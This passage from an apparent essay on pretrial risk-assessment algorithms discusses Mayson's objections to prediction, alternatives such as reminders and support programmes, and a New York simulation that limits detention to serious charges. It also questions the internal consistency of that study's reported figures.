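Guillaud (2026) describes an example of this from Boston in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique*, a French review of the book. The ambulance service wanted faster response times. Green could have looked for a better way to distribute ambulances, but the data showed that many calls came from people who needed social services. The city created a separate team for them, which also freed ambulances for emergencies. By analogy, a court worried about missed hearings might do better to arrange transport than to buy a more accurate score.

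### Mayson's objection to prediction itself

Mayson agrees that the problem goes beyond the formula, but does not conclude that courts should discard the tools. Every prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, any competent forecast of arrest, whether from a judge's intuition or a statistical model, will assign them higher risk on average.

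Mayson argues that deleting inputs cannot solve this problem, because if an event is more common in one group, the factors that predict it will tend to be more common in that group too. Ignoring race can even make things worse. When she was a public defender in New Orleans, three past arrests suggested little about a Black man except that he lived there, whereas a white man with three arrests was unusual because police hardly ever arrested white men. A tool that ignores race treats the two records as equal evidence of danger.

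Mayson also rejects equalising error rates, partly because she, like Corbett-Davies and Goel, wants people with the same risk to get the same label. The method could also harm the people it is meant to help. If a tool misses half of the reoffenders in each group, and one group has more reoffenders, that group has more missed reoffenders and probably more victims.

She adds that demanding equal treatment for people with the same eventual outcome is incoherent, because nobody knows the outcomes when the court decides. This goes too far, because a court can use later outcomes to evaluate a tool without using them to score anyone. Doctors likewise do not know who is ill when they order a test, yet they sensibly judge the test by how often it gives healthy patients a wrong result.

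Her argument still rules out much current practice. American pretrial tools commonly predict arrest for any offence, and she thinks courts should stop predicting such arrests if they are a distorted measure of serious crime. If the data cannot support a fair forecast of serious crime either, she thinks the state should not restrain people based on any forecast, whether it comes from a formula or a judge.

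### What would replace the scores

The usual reply to abolition is that judges will predict anyway, from much the same facts, and that nobody will see how. Mayson calls this trading a precise mirror for a cloudy one. A researcher can change one input to a formula and see how the score changes, but cannot do that with a judge's reasoning. However, anyone with court records can calculate how often judges detain people of each race, so abandoning scores would not hide disparities.

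Mayson concedes that the evidence that the tools are more accurate is "not watertight" and that a bad formula can do wider damage than a bad judge. OxRec's errors, for example, distorted scores across the Netherlands for years.

Much of the dispute depends on what one compares the tools with. The Partnership on AI describes several possible standards, including perfect fairness and the performance of existing judges. Most participants in its discussions preferred to compare the tools with other reforms that might achieve the same aims. A tool could outperform a judge's intuition and still be a worse use of money than faster trials. Mayson herself suggests faster trials because they leave defendants less time to miss court or be rearrested.

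In *Interventions over Predictions* (2017), Chelsea Barabas and colleagues argue that researchers should use statistics to study what causes crime and what reduces it, rather than to forecast who will offend. Movva (2021) similarly asks whether data science could help explain the root causes of marginalisation.

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 defendants a 30 percent risk of missing court. The score does not show whether a text message reminder would help. Now suppose the court sends reminders to a random half, and 20 percent of that group miss court, compared with 30 percent of the others. The reminders have prevented about 50 missed dates among 500 people, but the old tool would still predict 30 percent for everyone. Green's 2020 paper cites research that calls such outdated estimates "zombie predictions".

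An experiment like this cannot fully replace prediction. If the court can drive only 50 people to their hearings, it has to predict which people a lift would help most. The experiment also does not settle what a judge should do tonight with a man accused of threatening to kill his wife. But it narrows the role of prediction to choosing among responses that already have evidence behind them.

### Using a high score to offer help

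Mayson proposes that the normal response to high risk should be support, with detention reserved for acute threats. Her main example is Supervision to Aid Reentry, a federal court programme in Philadelphia where she once volunteered. It accepts only people leaving prison with a medium or high PCRA risk rating. Judges ask them what they need, and lawyers, students and probation officers help with housing, jobs, old fines and suspended driving licences. Over eleven years, 15 percent of participants were rearrested or had their release revoked, compared with 35.8 percent of similar people outside the programme, though some of that gap may be due to differences in who joined.

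Using high scores to assign support, such as a job placement, instead of jail also shifts the harm of errors from people wrongly rated high risk to people wrongly rated low risk. In Broward County, COMPAS gave low scores to white reoffenders more often than to Black reoffenders, so white defendants would more often miss out on help.

Officials may keep the list of risky people but fail to provide the help. Mayson cites a policing strategy called focused deterrence, which promises social support to people at high risk of involvement in violence and threatens them with harsher punishment if they offend. She writes that in practice the support tends to disappear. After working on an algorithm to prevent shootings, Green learned that police departments across the country were using such systems to arrest people at risk instead of supporting them. A safer design would give the scores to a housing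 or health agency and keep them from police and prosecutors.

### Limiting detention to certain charges

A compromise is to keep the tool but let it affect fewer people. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Picard, Watkins and colleagues tested this using data on more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. They built a tool that used criminal history, current charge, age and sex to sort everyone into five risk categories. Its AUC for rearrest within two years was 0.745. They then simulated several rules for detention. A "serious charge" here means a violent felony or any domestic violence offence.

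| Who is detained | Black | Hispanic | White | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 31% | 25% | 22% | 27% |
| Top two risk categories | 37% | 29% | 18% | 31% |
| Highest category only | 22% | 16% | 10% | 18% |
| Serious charge, any risk | 21% | 19% | 15% | 19% |
| Serious charge and top two categories | 13% | 14% | 13% | 13% |

The last rule would halve detention and almost eliminate the racial gap. Picard and colleagues conclude that courts should keep the tools but use them sparingly, to decide which people facing serious charges need to be detained.

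The study's racial result is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to face a serious charge and more likely to be in the top two categories. For the combination to be equally common in both groups, 13 of every 15 white defendants with a serious charge would have to be in those categories, although only 18 percent of all white defendants were. The false positive rates are more clearly inconsistent. Detaining everyone in the top two categories would wrongly detain 10 percent of the white defendants who were not rearrested. A rule that detains only some of those people cannot wrongly detain more, but the study reports 14 percent for such a rule.

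The calculation may contain a mistake, or the simulated rule may have been broader than the description. The reduction in detention is more certain, because only 19 percent of defendants faced a serious charge. Any rule that requires a serious charge for detention would therefore cut detention by more than a quarter. Whether it would also remove the racial gap needs checking.

Picard and colleagues also considered a rule that would detain only people with a serious charge who were in the highest risk category. It would detain 3.1 percent of defendants. Among those who were not rearrested, it would wrongly detain 2.4 percent of Black defendants and 0.4 percent of white defendants. The gap would be only two percentage points, but Black defendants would still be wrongly detained at six times the rate of white defendants.

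The study does not estimate how many crimes people released under these rules would commit. Under any rule that allows detention only for serious charges, a man charged with his tenth car theft would go home, however high his risk score. The rules also rely heavily on accusations that no court has tested. In San Francisco, police officers' booking charges often led to stricter recommendations than the eventual convictions would have. A city that limits detention by charge would therefore need a prosecutor or judge to review the charge before anyone relies on it.
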